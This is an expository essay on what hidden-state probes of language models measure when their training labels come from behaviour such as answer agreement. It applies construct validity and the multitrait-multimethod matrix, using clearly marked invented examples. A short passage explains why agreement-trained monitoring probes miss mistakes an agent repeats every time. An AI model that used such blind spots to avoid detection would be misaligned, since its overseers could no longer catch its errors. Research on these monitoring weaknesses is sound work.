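# What Hidden-State Probes Measure When Their Labels Come from Model Behaviour

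## Hidden-state probes and the labels they are trained on

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model, which is left unchanged. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the model's confidence, as a sign that the model knows the answer, or as the chance that the answer is true. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but reference answers are expensive to collect and do not exist for many questions. Researchers therefore often base the labels on the model's behaviour, for example by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often its answers match. Such a label is a behavioural proxy for the property they want to measure, and a probe can predict the proxy very well without measuring that property.

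Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) note in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that earlier studies often treat probes, stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers as interchangeable estimates of one underlying state.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and hidden states 2,048 numbers long. Including the vector that enters the first layer, each token has 29 vectors, or about 59,000 numbers.

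In an early account of linear probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image-recognition network and measured how well it predicted the picture's category. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and made sure the probes did not influence the network. They also noted that probes can use labels other than picture categories, to test whether a layer holds information about any chosen factor. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$ learns to map $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$ from a dataset of pairs $(x, z)$ that the experimenter supplies.

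When $z$ is a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

$h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and $b$, and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, so that a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, because a probe with 2,048 weights and a few hundred questions could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training set.

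In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), $z$ stands for the correctness of the answer. The formula would be the same if $z$ stood for "most of the sampled answers agreed". *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which trained one type of classifier on one set of hidden states and changed only the labels, using correctness, semantic entropy (defined below) and the paper's own uncertainty score in turn.

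Larger probes bring little benefit. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal feature and found that linear probes on raw hidden states were hard to beat, as long as the test questions resembled the training questions. For one 8-billion-parameter model, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled examples.

An experimenter must also choose which token's hidden state to read. Two common choices are the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer, and the last token of the answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) used both. The choice limits what a probe can measure. If a model answers the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, its hidden state at the end of the question was identical both times, so a probe there must give both answers the same score. Such a probe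 can estimate how well the model tends to do on the question, but not whether a particular answer is correct. At the end of the answer, the hidden state also depends on what the model wrote. It is easy to mix up the two positions. An early version of the code by Ghosh and colleagues kept recording after the model had started to answer, so output tokens leaked into states that were meant to cover only the question. They fixed the error and added a test for it.

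The standard metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

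AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the scores would imply different probabilities. This matters because experimenters often rebalance their training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained its probes on an even split of labels, although only 17% of the states from one model were positive. A raw score of 0.5 from such a probe does not mean a 50% chance of a positive label in ordinary use.

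An AUROC is also specific to the label it is computed against. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 against agreement labels ranks questions well by agreement, but how well it ranks them by correctness must be measured separately.

### The main kinds of label

A correctness label records whether the model's answer matches an external reference answer, which requires deciding what counts as a match. Srey and colleagues compared a word-overlap score, a trained alignment score and the verdict of another language model, and the probes did best with the language model's verdicts. With several samples per question, the label can be the share of samples that are correct, $n_{\text{correct}}/K$ for $K$ samples, or a yes-or-no label for whether the most common answer is correct. Ding (2026) separates these two labels in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*.

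Answer agreement needs no reference. It is the share of samples that give the most common answer:

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{K}$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ counts the samples in the majority. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this as the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score. The idea grew out of a method for getting better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many lines of reasoning for each problem and kept the answer that most of them reached. They noticed that agreement rose with accuracy on school mathematics problems, and suggested reading low agreement as low confidence. Agreement has a floor that depends on the question: with four options it cannot fall below about a quarter, whereas on a competition problem whose answer may be any integer from 0 to 999 it can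 fall much further.

Agreement is also called self-consistency, which causes confusion. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the term for a count of how many of ten samples were *correct*. That count predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.999, as expected, since it is computed using the reference answer.

Exact matching breaks down when answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how widely they scatter. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group when each entails the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. The discrete version then needs only counts. If group $i$ holds $n_i$ of the $K$ samples,

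$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{K}$$

$H$, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, is 0 when every sample means the same thing and $\ln K$ when every sample means something different. The software can group samples incorrectly. For example, when asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as different meanings, which made the entropy high.

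To train a logistic probe, researchers usually split the entropy values into "high" and "low". Kossen and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes squared variation within the two groups, and Ghosh and colleagues use the median for each combination of model and question set. With both methods, a question's label depends on the other questions in the set, so an entropy that counts as high among easy questions can count as low among hard ones.

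Verbalized confidence is the answer a model gives when asked how sure it is. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability", with "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a tenth of the probability scale. The form of the question greatly affects the answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model in situations that called for uncertainty wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

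Other behaviours can serve as labels. The probes in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) predict whether a model will change its answer when asked to reconsider.

### One question, several labels

A hypothetical example shows how much these labels can differ. Someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once. When asked how sure it is of Sydney, it gives 90%.

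| Label | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 7/10 | 0.7 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | about 0.80 nats |
| Share of samples correct | 2/10 | 0.2 |
| Most common answer correct | Sydney is not the capital | 0 |
| Verbalized confidence | as stated | 90% |

A probe trained on stated confidence would learn to score this question high, and one trained on correctness would learn to score it low. A label based on agreement would depend on the cutoff, since the question counts as confident at 0.5 but not at 0.8, the level Ding uses to mark high agreement. The entropy is about a third of its maximum of 2.30 nats, so a label based on it would depend on the other questions in the set.

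If the model instead answers Canberra seven times and Sydney twice, agreement is still 0.7 and entropy is still 0.80, but the share correct rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Both measures depend only on the sizes of the groups, which are the same in the two cases, so no formula based only on those sizes can distinguish them. If agreement predicts correctness on some set of questions, it does so because the largest group is usually the right one on those questions.

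Sets of votes with the same agreement can also differ in entropy. If seven of ten votes are for Sydney, agreement is 0.7. Entropy is 0.61 if the other three votes are all for Canberra, and 0.94 if they are for three different cities.

### From construct to probe score

The property a measure is meant to capture is its construct. For a probe trained on agreement, the path from the construct to the final number runs like this:

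construct → behaviour → label → probe score

Suppose the construct is the model's chance of answering correctly. The behaviour is a batch of sampled answers, the label is the share in the largest group of matching answers, and the probe score is a prediction of that label from a hidden state. Each step from construct to score needs its own argument. The link between the chance of being right and the sampled answers rests on a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones. Ding lists other reasons answers may coincide, including a memorized shortcut, a misconception shared by every sample, and a preference for options in a certain position. The label also depends on the grouping rule, the number of samples and the cutoff, any of which can contaminate it. In training, the probe can then learn to use anything in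 the hidden state that varies with the label. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), where a model searches the web before it answers, that may include gaps or conflicts in the search results. Belinkov stresses that even a probe that predicts its label well shows only a correlation, and the model may not use the information.

So a good score on agreement labels is compatible with at least five readings of what the probe picks up:

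- the spread of answers, meaning how much they would vary if someone sampled again
- the model's chance of being right
- stored knowledge, meaning whether the model can produce the fact under some wording of the question
- question difficulty
- question format, such as yes-or-no against open-ended

Interpreting the probe's output as the spread of answers stays closest to the label and assumes the least. Interpreting it as the chance of being right requires an extra premise, which fails in the Australia example. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods, arguing that sampling measures a model's uncertainty about a prompt, whereas a probe on a given answer measures whether the network distinguishes that answer as truthful. There is some evidence that the two kinds of information differ. In *Operational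 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on correctness still separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.69, among answers that all the other readable samples agreed with. Only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so the AUROC is a rough estimate.

Whether a model has stored a fact is a separate question. The invented model produced Canberra twice, so it has stored the fact, and a clearer wording might elicit it more often. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests for this by rephrasing questions without adding information. Models then answered some of the questions they had failed, but never got others right. Agreement on a single wording would not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

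Difficulty is harder to define, because it depends on who is answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes on hidden states before generation captured a form of difficulty that differed from human judgments and better predicted the model's success. Probes may also be detecting question format, which is the least interesting explanation but sometimes the most likely. On a biomedical question set, Kossen and colleagues got very high AUROCs for predicting entropy even from early layers, and traced this to the set's yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few distinct answers, so a probe could do well just by recognizing them.

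On an ordinary test set, these properties are correlated. Hard questions tend to make the answers both more varied and less accurate, so a high AUROC fits all five readings about equally well. Only questions on which the properties diverge can distinguish between the readings.

The choice of reading matters because people build systems on these scores. A system that abstains refuses the questions with the lowest scores. If the score tracks only the spread of answers, the system will let through errors the model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy does not catch these errors either. Routing sends each question to a cheaper or a stronger model, and *Scout Before You Route* (2026) does it with probes on a small model's activations that predict whether each candidate model will succeed. A router whose score tracked format would send every yes-or-no question to the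 cheap model, including the hard ones. In monitoring, a probe is used to detect an AI agent's mistakes as it works. A monitor trained on agreement would miss a wrong tool call that the agent makes every time. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) checks monitoring probes against the correct tool call and urges researchers to report what their labels represent.

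## Construct validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists faced the problem of rival interpretations decades before anyone trained a probe. A questionnaire produces a score that predicts something, and its maker calls that score anxiety or intelligence. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a test's maker should investigate before publishing it, and introduced the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

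### Why one good prediction is not enough

An employer who gives job applicants a test with wooden blocks may only want to predict job performance, in which case a correlation between scores and performance is enough. The correlation is not enough when someone interprets the score as a measure of a quality that no available criterion fully defines. A reference answer and a large batch of samples, where they exist, come close to an adequate criterion for a model's chance of being right, but no one has a comparable criterion for its confidence or its knowledge.

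Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. But if the test's maker claims it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. The two interpretations imply different correlations with other measures. In the example, those correlations fit anxiety much better than ambition. The test correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

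A construct's nomological network is the set of laws that ties it to observations and to other constructs. We are justified in naming a measure after a construct when the network's predictions come true. For a probe trained on answer agreement, the interpretations "chance of being right" and "spread of answers" both imply higher scores on easy questions. They imply different scores in the Australia example, where Sydney took seven votes out of ten. The score should be low if the probe measures the chance of being right and fairly high if it measures the spread of answers. The two interpretations also differ when someone plants a wrong answer in the prompt and the model adopts it, because agreement then rises while the chance of being right falls. Testing varied predictions like these gives stronger evidence than repeating the same test, so five more question sets with agreement as the criterion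 would add little.

A correlation can also be too high. Schoolchildren's scores on an intelligence test should rise with age, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age would be suspect because it would measure little else. Similarly, a probe that reproduced agreement perfectly would be a poor measure of the chance of being right, because agreement misses consistent errors.

The criterion may be no better than the test it is used to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because he had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is then another fallible sample of the trait, with no special authority over the test. Likewise, an agreement label is one sign of confidence among several, and using it as the label does not make it more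 authoritative than the others.

Psychologists often skip this work themselves. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them quantify a nomological network, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a table that a researcher can check by eye. They observe that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both systematically affect the scores. In a case from 1920, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Edward Thorndike attributed this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. Variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance, and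 a researcher who uses only one method cannot separate it from variation that comes from the trait.

The remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and to correlate everything with everything. The resulting matrix has four kinds of cell:

- same trait, same method: the reliability of each measure, meaning how well it agrees with a repetition of itself
- different traits, same method
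- same trait, different methods: the validity values
- different traits, different methods

Campbell and Fiske then ask four things of the numbers.

1. The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence of convergent validity.
2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.
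3. A measure should correlate more highly with the same trait measured another way than with a different trait measured the same way.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The last three concern discriminant validity. Published measures often failed the second, though it looks too obvious to need stating. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as scored by a word-association test. Another well-known failure was a test of social intelligence. On its figures, social intelligence was not a separate trait, because the test's memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated less with one another (0.23 to 0.31) than with the matching parts of an ordinary mental test (0.31 to 0.48).

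Two clearly distinct methods are enough to show convergence, but evidence of discrimination is always partial. A study can show that a measure differs from traits B and C without ruling out that the measure reflects some trait D that nobody included.

### An invented matrix for language models

The same table can hold measures of a language model. The correlations then run over questions instead of people. Take two traits, the model's chance of being right on a question and the spread of its sampled answers, and three methods: a probe, stated confidence and repeated sampling. That makes six measures:

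| | Chance of being right | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe trained on the share of samples that are correct | Probe trained on answer agreement |
| Stated confidence | The model says how likely its answer is to be correct | The model says how many of ten new answers would match |
| Repeated sampling | Share of samples that match the reference answer | Answer agreement |

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Spread is reverse-scored, so a high number means little spread and most correlations should be positive. Reliabilities are in brackets and validity values are in bold.

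**Invented matrix A: the traits dominate**

| | Probe: right | Probe: spread | Stated: right | Stated: spread | Sampled: right | Sampled: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: right | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: spread | 0.42 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Stated: right | **0.56** | 0.28 | (0.80) | | | |
| Stated: spread | 0.28 | **0.56** | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
| Sampled: right | **0.64** | 0.32 | **0.56** | 0.28 | (0.85) | |
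| Sampled: spread | 0.32 | **0.64** | 0.28 | **0.56** | 0.42 | (0.85) |

Matrix A passes because its lowest validity value, 0.56, is higher than any correlation between different traits. The highest of those is 0.32 across methods and 0.42 within a single method. The two traits correlate, as they should on an ordinary question set, but each measure correlates more strongly with other measures of the same trait.

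**Invented matrix B: method variance dominates**

| | Probe: right | Probe: spread | Stated: right | Stated: spread | Sampled: right | Sampled: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: right | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: spread | 0.70 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Stated: right | **0.20** | 0.12 | (0.80) | | | |
| Stated: spread | 0.12 | **0.20** | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Sampled: right | **0.66** | 0.60 | **0.20** | 0.12 | (0.85) | |
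| Sampled: spread | 0.60 | **0.66** | 0.12 | **0.20** | 0.70 | (0.85) |

In matrix B, every measure correlates at 0.70 with the other trait measured by the same method, so the third criterion fails throughout. The agreement probe correlates at 0.66 with sampled agreement, slightly above the 0.64 in matrix A, so a paper that reported only this correlation would have a slightly better result under B. But the same probe also correlates at 0.60 with the share of correct samples, so only 0.06 of the 0.66 is specific to the trait, compared with 0.32 in matrix A.

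Probes and sampling could easily overlap in this way, because both probes learned from labels computed on batches of samples. Campbell and Fiske anticipated that when two methods share variance, every correlation between them rises, including the validity values. A researcher can then judge only "relative validity", meaning how far a validity value exceeds the neighbouring correlations.

The matrix needs at least two traits, but with only two there is just one pair to correlate, so the fourth criterion can check little more than whether that correlation keeps its sign and rough size across methods. Campbell and Fiske also advise including traits that should be unrelated. For a language model, one such trait might be the formality of its answers. If a formality probe correlated strongly with both confidence probes, the correlations would probably come from the probing method.

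### Why a probe trained on samples is not an independent method

Campbell and Fiske call agreement between two measures reliability when the methods are as similar as possible and validity when they are as different as possible, with a continuum between. Splitting ten samples into two batches of five and correlating the agreement within each batch is a test of reliability. Correlating the agreement among all ten samples with the score of a probe trained to predict that agreement is only slightly closer to a test of validity, because the probe is a fitted substitute for sampling. A high correlation on new questions shows that the substitute works.

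A probe that predicts agreement among sampled answers is useful because it needs only one pass through the question, while sampling needs ten full answers. Cronbach and Meehl classify this kind of result as concurrent validity, and their example is a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. But the probe's success does not show that agreement measures the chance of being right, just as the multiple-choice test does not show that dictation measures literacy.

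A defender of the probe can reply that the two methods have different inputs, since the probe uses activations and the other method uses text. This reply has some merit, because Campbell and Fiske recommend different data sources where full independence is impossible. Training also doesn't guarantee that the probe will succeed. If the hidden state at the end of a question held no information about how the answers would vary, no amount of training would make the probe work on new questions.

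The reply fails on what independence is for. Campbell and Fiske want there to be "no prior reason for believing that they share method variance", and here the training procedure is such a reason. Suppose the agreement label $y$ on a question is the sum of three uncorrelated parts:

$$y = T + M + e$$

$T$ is the part that reflects the chance of being right. $M$ is everything else that systematically moves agreement, such as a shared misconception, a yes-or-no format or a rule that groups answers badly. $e$ is the luck of the draw in one batch of samples. A regression trained on hidden states $h$ to minimize squared error approaches, with enough data,

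$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[T \mid h] + \mathbb{E}[M \mid h]$$

Training averages out $e$, which no hidden state can predict. It cannot separate $T$ from $M$, so the probe learns whatever the hidden state predicts of either. If $T$, $M$ and $e$ account for 30%, 50% and 20% of the variance in the labels, a probe that recovered $M$ perfectly and $T$ not at all would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with agreement on new questions, and zero with the chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but a probe could predict agreement well without measuring $T$ under any split in which $M$ is large and easy to read from the hidden state.

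The difference between activations and text is also smaller than it sounds. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state at the current position. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, ten samples are ten draws from a distribution fixed by the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Agreement among the samples is a noisy estimate of the largest probability in that distribution, and a probe on the same hidden state uses the vector that determines the distribution. The link is less direct for longer answers because each sampled token changes what follows, but the samples still start from that state.

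Campbell and Fiske's best data set, an assessment of trainee clinical psychologists, had a milder form of this problem. The trainees rated themselves, three teammates rated them, and so did the assessment staff, who had already seen the other ratings. On assertiveness, staff and teammates correlated at 0.71, staff and self at 0.48, and teammates and self at 0.46. Staff may have matched teammates more closely because they had seen the ratings, or because both groups judged from outside and both scores combined three judges. Campbell and Fiske thought the ratings had influenced the staff little, but still gave the most weight to the comparison between teammates and self. The problem is more severe for a probe trained on agreement, because its weights are chosen to reproduce the other method's ratings as closely as possible.

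Comparisons are more informative when the probe was not trained on the measure it is compared with. One can train a probe on correctness labels from a reference key and compare its scores with agreement, or compare an agreement probe with stated confidence, as researchers have since done on shared sets of questions. Neither score is then fitted to the other, although the methods are far from maximally different because they all depend on one model.

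The best argument for the probe comes from Cronbach and Meehl's "bootstraps" effect, in which a test that starts from a crude criterion can end up better than the criterion. People first judged temperature by touch and accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly matched what they felt, but no one now checks its readings by touch. Similarly, Binet's intelligence scale first won acceptance because it tended to match teachers' judgments, and psychologists later trusted the score over the teacher.

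A probe could follow this path, because its labels are noisy. If a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, the share of that answer in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so many batches will show 0.6 or 0.8. A probe trained on thousands of such labels can average out much of that noise, and may track the underlying rate better than a fresh batch does, which would make it a better measure of spread. To become a better measure of the chance of being right, it would need regular relations with something other than agreement, just as the thermometer had regular relations with melting points and gas pressure, not only with touch. The obvious candidate is correctness, which a probe trained on agreement would have to predict better than agreement does.

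### Published uses with language models

Few researchers have applied these tools to language models, and most of them studied personality or evaluation scores rather than confidence. The difficulties they had also apply to studying confidence.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. Contreras found five traits, including boldness, guardedness and verbosity, and correlated them with questionnaire scores on the Big Five, the standard human personality traits. The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after a correction for the number of tests. This does not establish that the two sets of traits are distinct, because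 with only 25 models a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant after the correction. Contreras acknowledges that the matrix has "almost no resolving power" for single cells. Both questionnaires also used the same five-point scale, so the traits in the matrix vary much more than the methods.

Two further results bear more directly on confidence. Contreras measured the same tendencies with statements to rate and with short scenarios to choose between, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (a mean correlation of −0.07). Both formats are self-report, so even a modest change of method was enough to eliminate agreement between the measures. In the other result, models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of what they wrote, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had checked self-report against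 the language-model judges alone would have found good convergence. The gap may reflect something the automated methods share, though the sample is too small to rule out a single common factor behind all three scores.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, built a full matrix from 5,001 Reddit posts. They profiled each post on 26 traits by two methods, one based on word lists and the other on patterns that GPT-4o picked out. The same trait measured by the two methods correlated at 0.06 on average and never above 0.12. Correlations between different traits were about as low. Within each post, however, the two 26-trait profiles correlated at 0.71 on average. They conclude that the methods capture the same constructs with different calibrations.

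That conclusion is hard to accept because a correlation does not change when one method's scores are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount, so a calibration difference of that kind cannot lower it to 0.06. A simpler explanation for the high profile correlations is that both methods give nearly everyone a high score for benevolence and a low one for gambling, which would make any two profiles look alike, even those of two different people. GPT-4o also turned both sets of features into trait scores, so a typical profile could come from that shared step. The traits fail Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. A similar mistake is possible with confidence measures, because two of them can have matching averages on every question set and still give different predictions of which questions within a set the model will get right.

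*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a more theoretical paper, sorts nine evaluation metrics by trait and by method, where the methods are ways of disturbing the prompt, such as paraphrase or translation. Each method in its table is used for only one trait. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons need the same methods to be used across traits, because otherwise no cell compares different traits measured the same way.

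A full matrix demands a lot of data, and Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test that needs only one measurement of the unwanted property. It asks whether a score predicts the intended outcome better than one it should not be predicting. The simplest version runs as follows:

1. On held-out data, fit a separate curve that turns the score into a probability for each outcome.
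2. For each case $i$, compute the prediction loss on both outcomes and take the difference, $\Delta_i = L_{i,\text{unwanted}} - L_{i,\text{intended}}$.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less.

Rejecting the null is evidence that the score follows the intended outcome more closely, but failing to reject it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

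Coston tried a version of the test with several intended outcomes on a model that predicts law students' grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of applicants. That figure is hard to interpret because 93% of applicants are coded as white, so even a useless score, once calibrated, would give every applicant a 0.93 probability of being white. For the white applicants, that is a log loss of only 0.07, compared with 0.69 for an outcome that splits evenly, such as having first-year grades above the median. The original score does carry information about race, with an AUROC of 0.89. But a version of the score trained to hide race also failed, although its correlation with race was only 0.10, which suggests that the base rate explains much of the failure.

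A researcher can put a probe through this test, with correctness as the intended outcome and high agreement or a yes-or-no format as the unwanted one. The labels should have similar base rates, or the probe's losses should be compared with those of a constant guess. A probe trained on agreement would probably fail when agreement is the unwanted outcome, and the failure would accurately reflect what it had learned.

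### Whether the attribute must exist and cause the scores

All of these methods judge validity by patterns of correlation. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this confuses validity with the evidence for it. On their account, a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is therefore valid because heat expands mercury, and if heat had no such effect, no pattern of correlations would make the thermometer valid. An instrument could also be valid before anyone had gathered evidence that it was.

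Applied strictly, this definition implies that the scores cannot measure the chance of being right in the causal sense, because that chance depends on Australian law as well as on the model. If Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney tomorrow, the chance of being right in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.7, but the model's hidden states, sampled answers and stated confidence would stay the same, and so would the scores. At most, the scores measure something inside the model that usually goes along with the chance of being right. The spread of answers is a better candidate for what they measure, because it is a property of the model and the hidden state that a probe reads helps to produce it.

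Defenders of the older tradition can reply with Cronbach and Meehl's own claim that one validates "a principle for making inferences" and not a test. Later theorists such as Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed this into the dominant view that validity belongs to interpretations and uses of scores, which also shaped the 1999 American standards for educational and psychological testing. On this view, one should ask whether a given inference from a probe's score is sound. The same score may support the inference that a question will get scattered answers but not the inference that a particular answer is probably wrong. Asking whether the probe as such is valid would hide this difference. Also on this view, a score can support an inference about correctness without being caused by correctness, as long as the two are related on the questions where someone means to use the score.

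Supporters of the causal account can answer that a cause should not be left out of the definition just because it is hard to establish. For probes, the two sides disagree less than it seems. A system that uses a probe to decide when to abstain needs only a dependable inference, which correlations on the right questions can support. But someone who says that the probe has found the model's confidence is claiming that an internal state exists and causes both the score and the behaviour. Correlations alone cannot settle that claim, but experimenters can alter a model's hidden states and see whether its behaviour changes.

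## Criterion contamination in training labels

Training fits a probe to its labels, so faults in the labels become faults in the probe. Personnel psychologists faced the same problem when they validated hiring tests against measures of job performance. They call such a measure the criterion and have worked out in some detail how it can be faulty.

### Contamination and deficiency in personnel selection

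During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces built tests to select pilots, navigators and bombardiers. An obvious criterion for a bombardier was circular error, the distance by which practice bombs missed the target. Robert Thorndike's 1947 report on the programme's methods gives several estimates of how consistent this error was from one mission to another. The median was 0.08, so the criterion was mostly noise. Consistency was somewhat higher when the whole crew stayed together, which fitted other evidence that the error depended on the pilot as much as on the bombardier. Keeping crews together made the criterion more consistent partly because the same pilot's skill affected the bombardier's score on each mission.

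Thorndike (1949), in *Personnel Selection*, a book based on that report, defined the "ultimate criterion" as the complete final goal of selecting or training people. Practical criteria only approximate it. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, classified the ways in which they fall short. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists four, and each has a counterpart in probe labels:

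- Criterion deficiency is the omission of something that belongs to the construct. If the construct is the chance of being right, an agreement label omits whether the repeated answer is true.
- Criterion contamination is the inclusion of something that does not belong. Agreement rises when a question offers few options, and falls when software splits one meaning into two groups.
- Scale unit bias means that equal steps on the scale stand for unequal amounts. With ten samples, agreement runs from 0.5 to 1 on a yes-or-no question and from 0.1 to 1 on an open-ended one, so 0.6 is near the minimum in one case and far above it in the other.
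- Criterion distortion is the wrong weighting of parts. An equal average of agreement and stated confidence has this fault if one of them is a much better guide to the construct.

Agreement labels omit consistent errors, which are also hard to detect by other means. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), neither a linear probe nor a model fine-tuned to state the probe's scores detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

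Contamination does the most harm when the contaminant also correlates with the predictor. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) takes this point from Brogden and Taylor and illustrates it with military training grades. These grades come largely from written tests, so they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does. If so, an aptitude test that also rewards verbal ability will predict the grades better than it predicts job performance.

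For a probe, the predictor is the hidden state. Suppose an experimenter samples a random half of the questions at a higher temperature, which makes each token choice more random. Agreement falls on those questions, but the hidden state at the end of the question stays the same because temperature affects only the sampling. The probe cannot learn the difference, so it acts as noise. If the experimenter instead uses the higher temperature for one whole question set, the probe can learn to recognize that set from its wording. The main concern is therefore contaminants that come from the question itself, such as format, topic and length, which are usually easy to read from a hidden state.

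### When the predictor influences the criterion

A supervisor who has seen an employee's test score may give a higher rating because of it. The rating will then agree with the test even if the test measures nothing useful. Bingham and Freyd (1926) similarly warned in their chapter *Criteria of Vocational Success* that raters who know which tests are in use tend to judge workers by success in the tests instead of success in the job.

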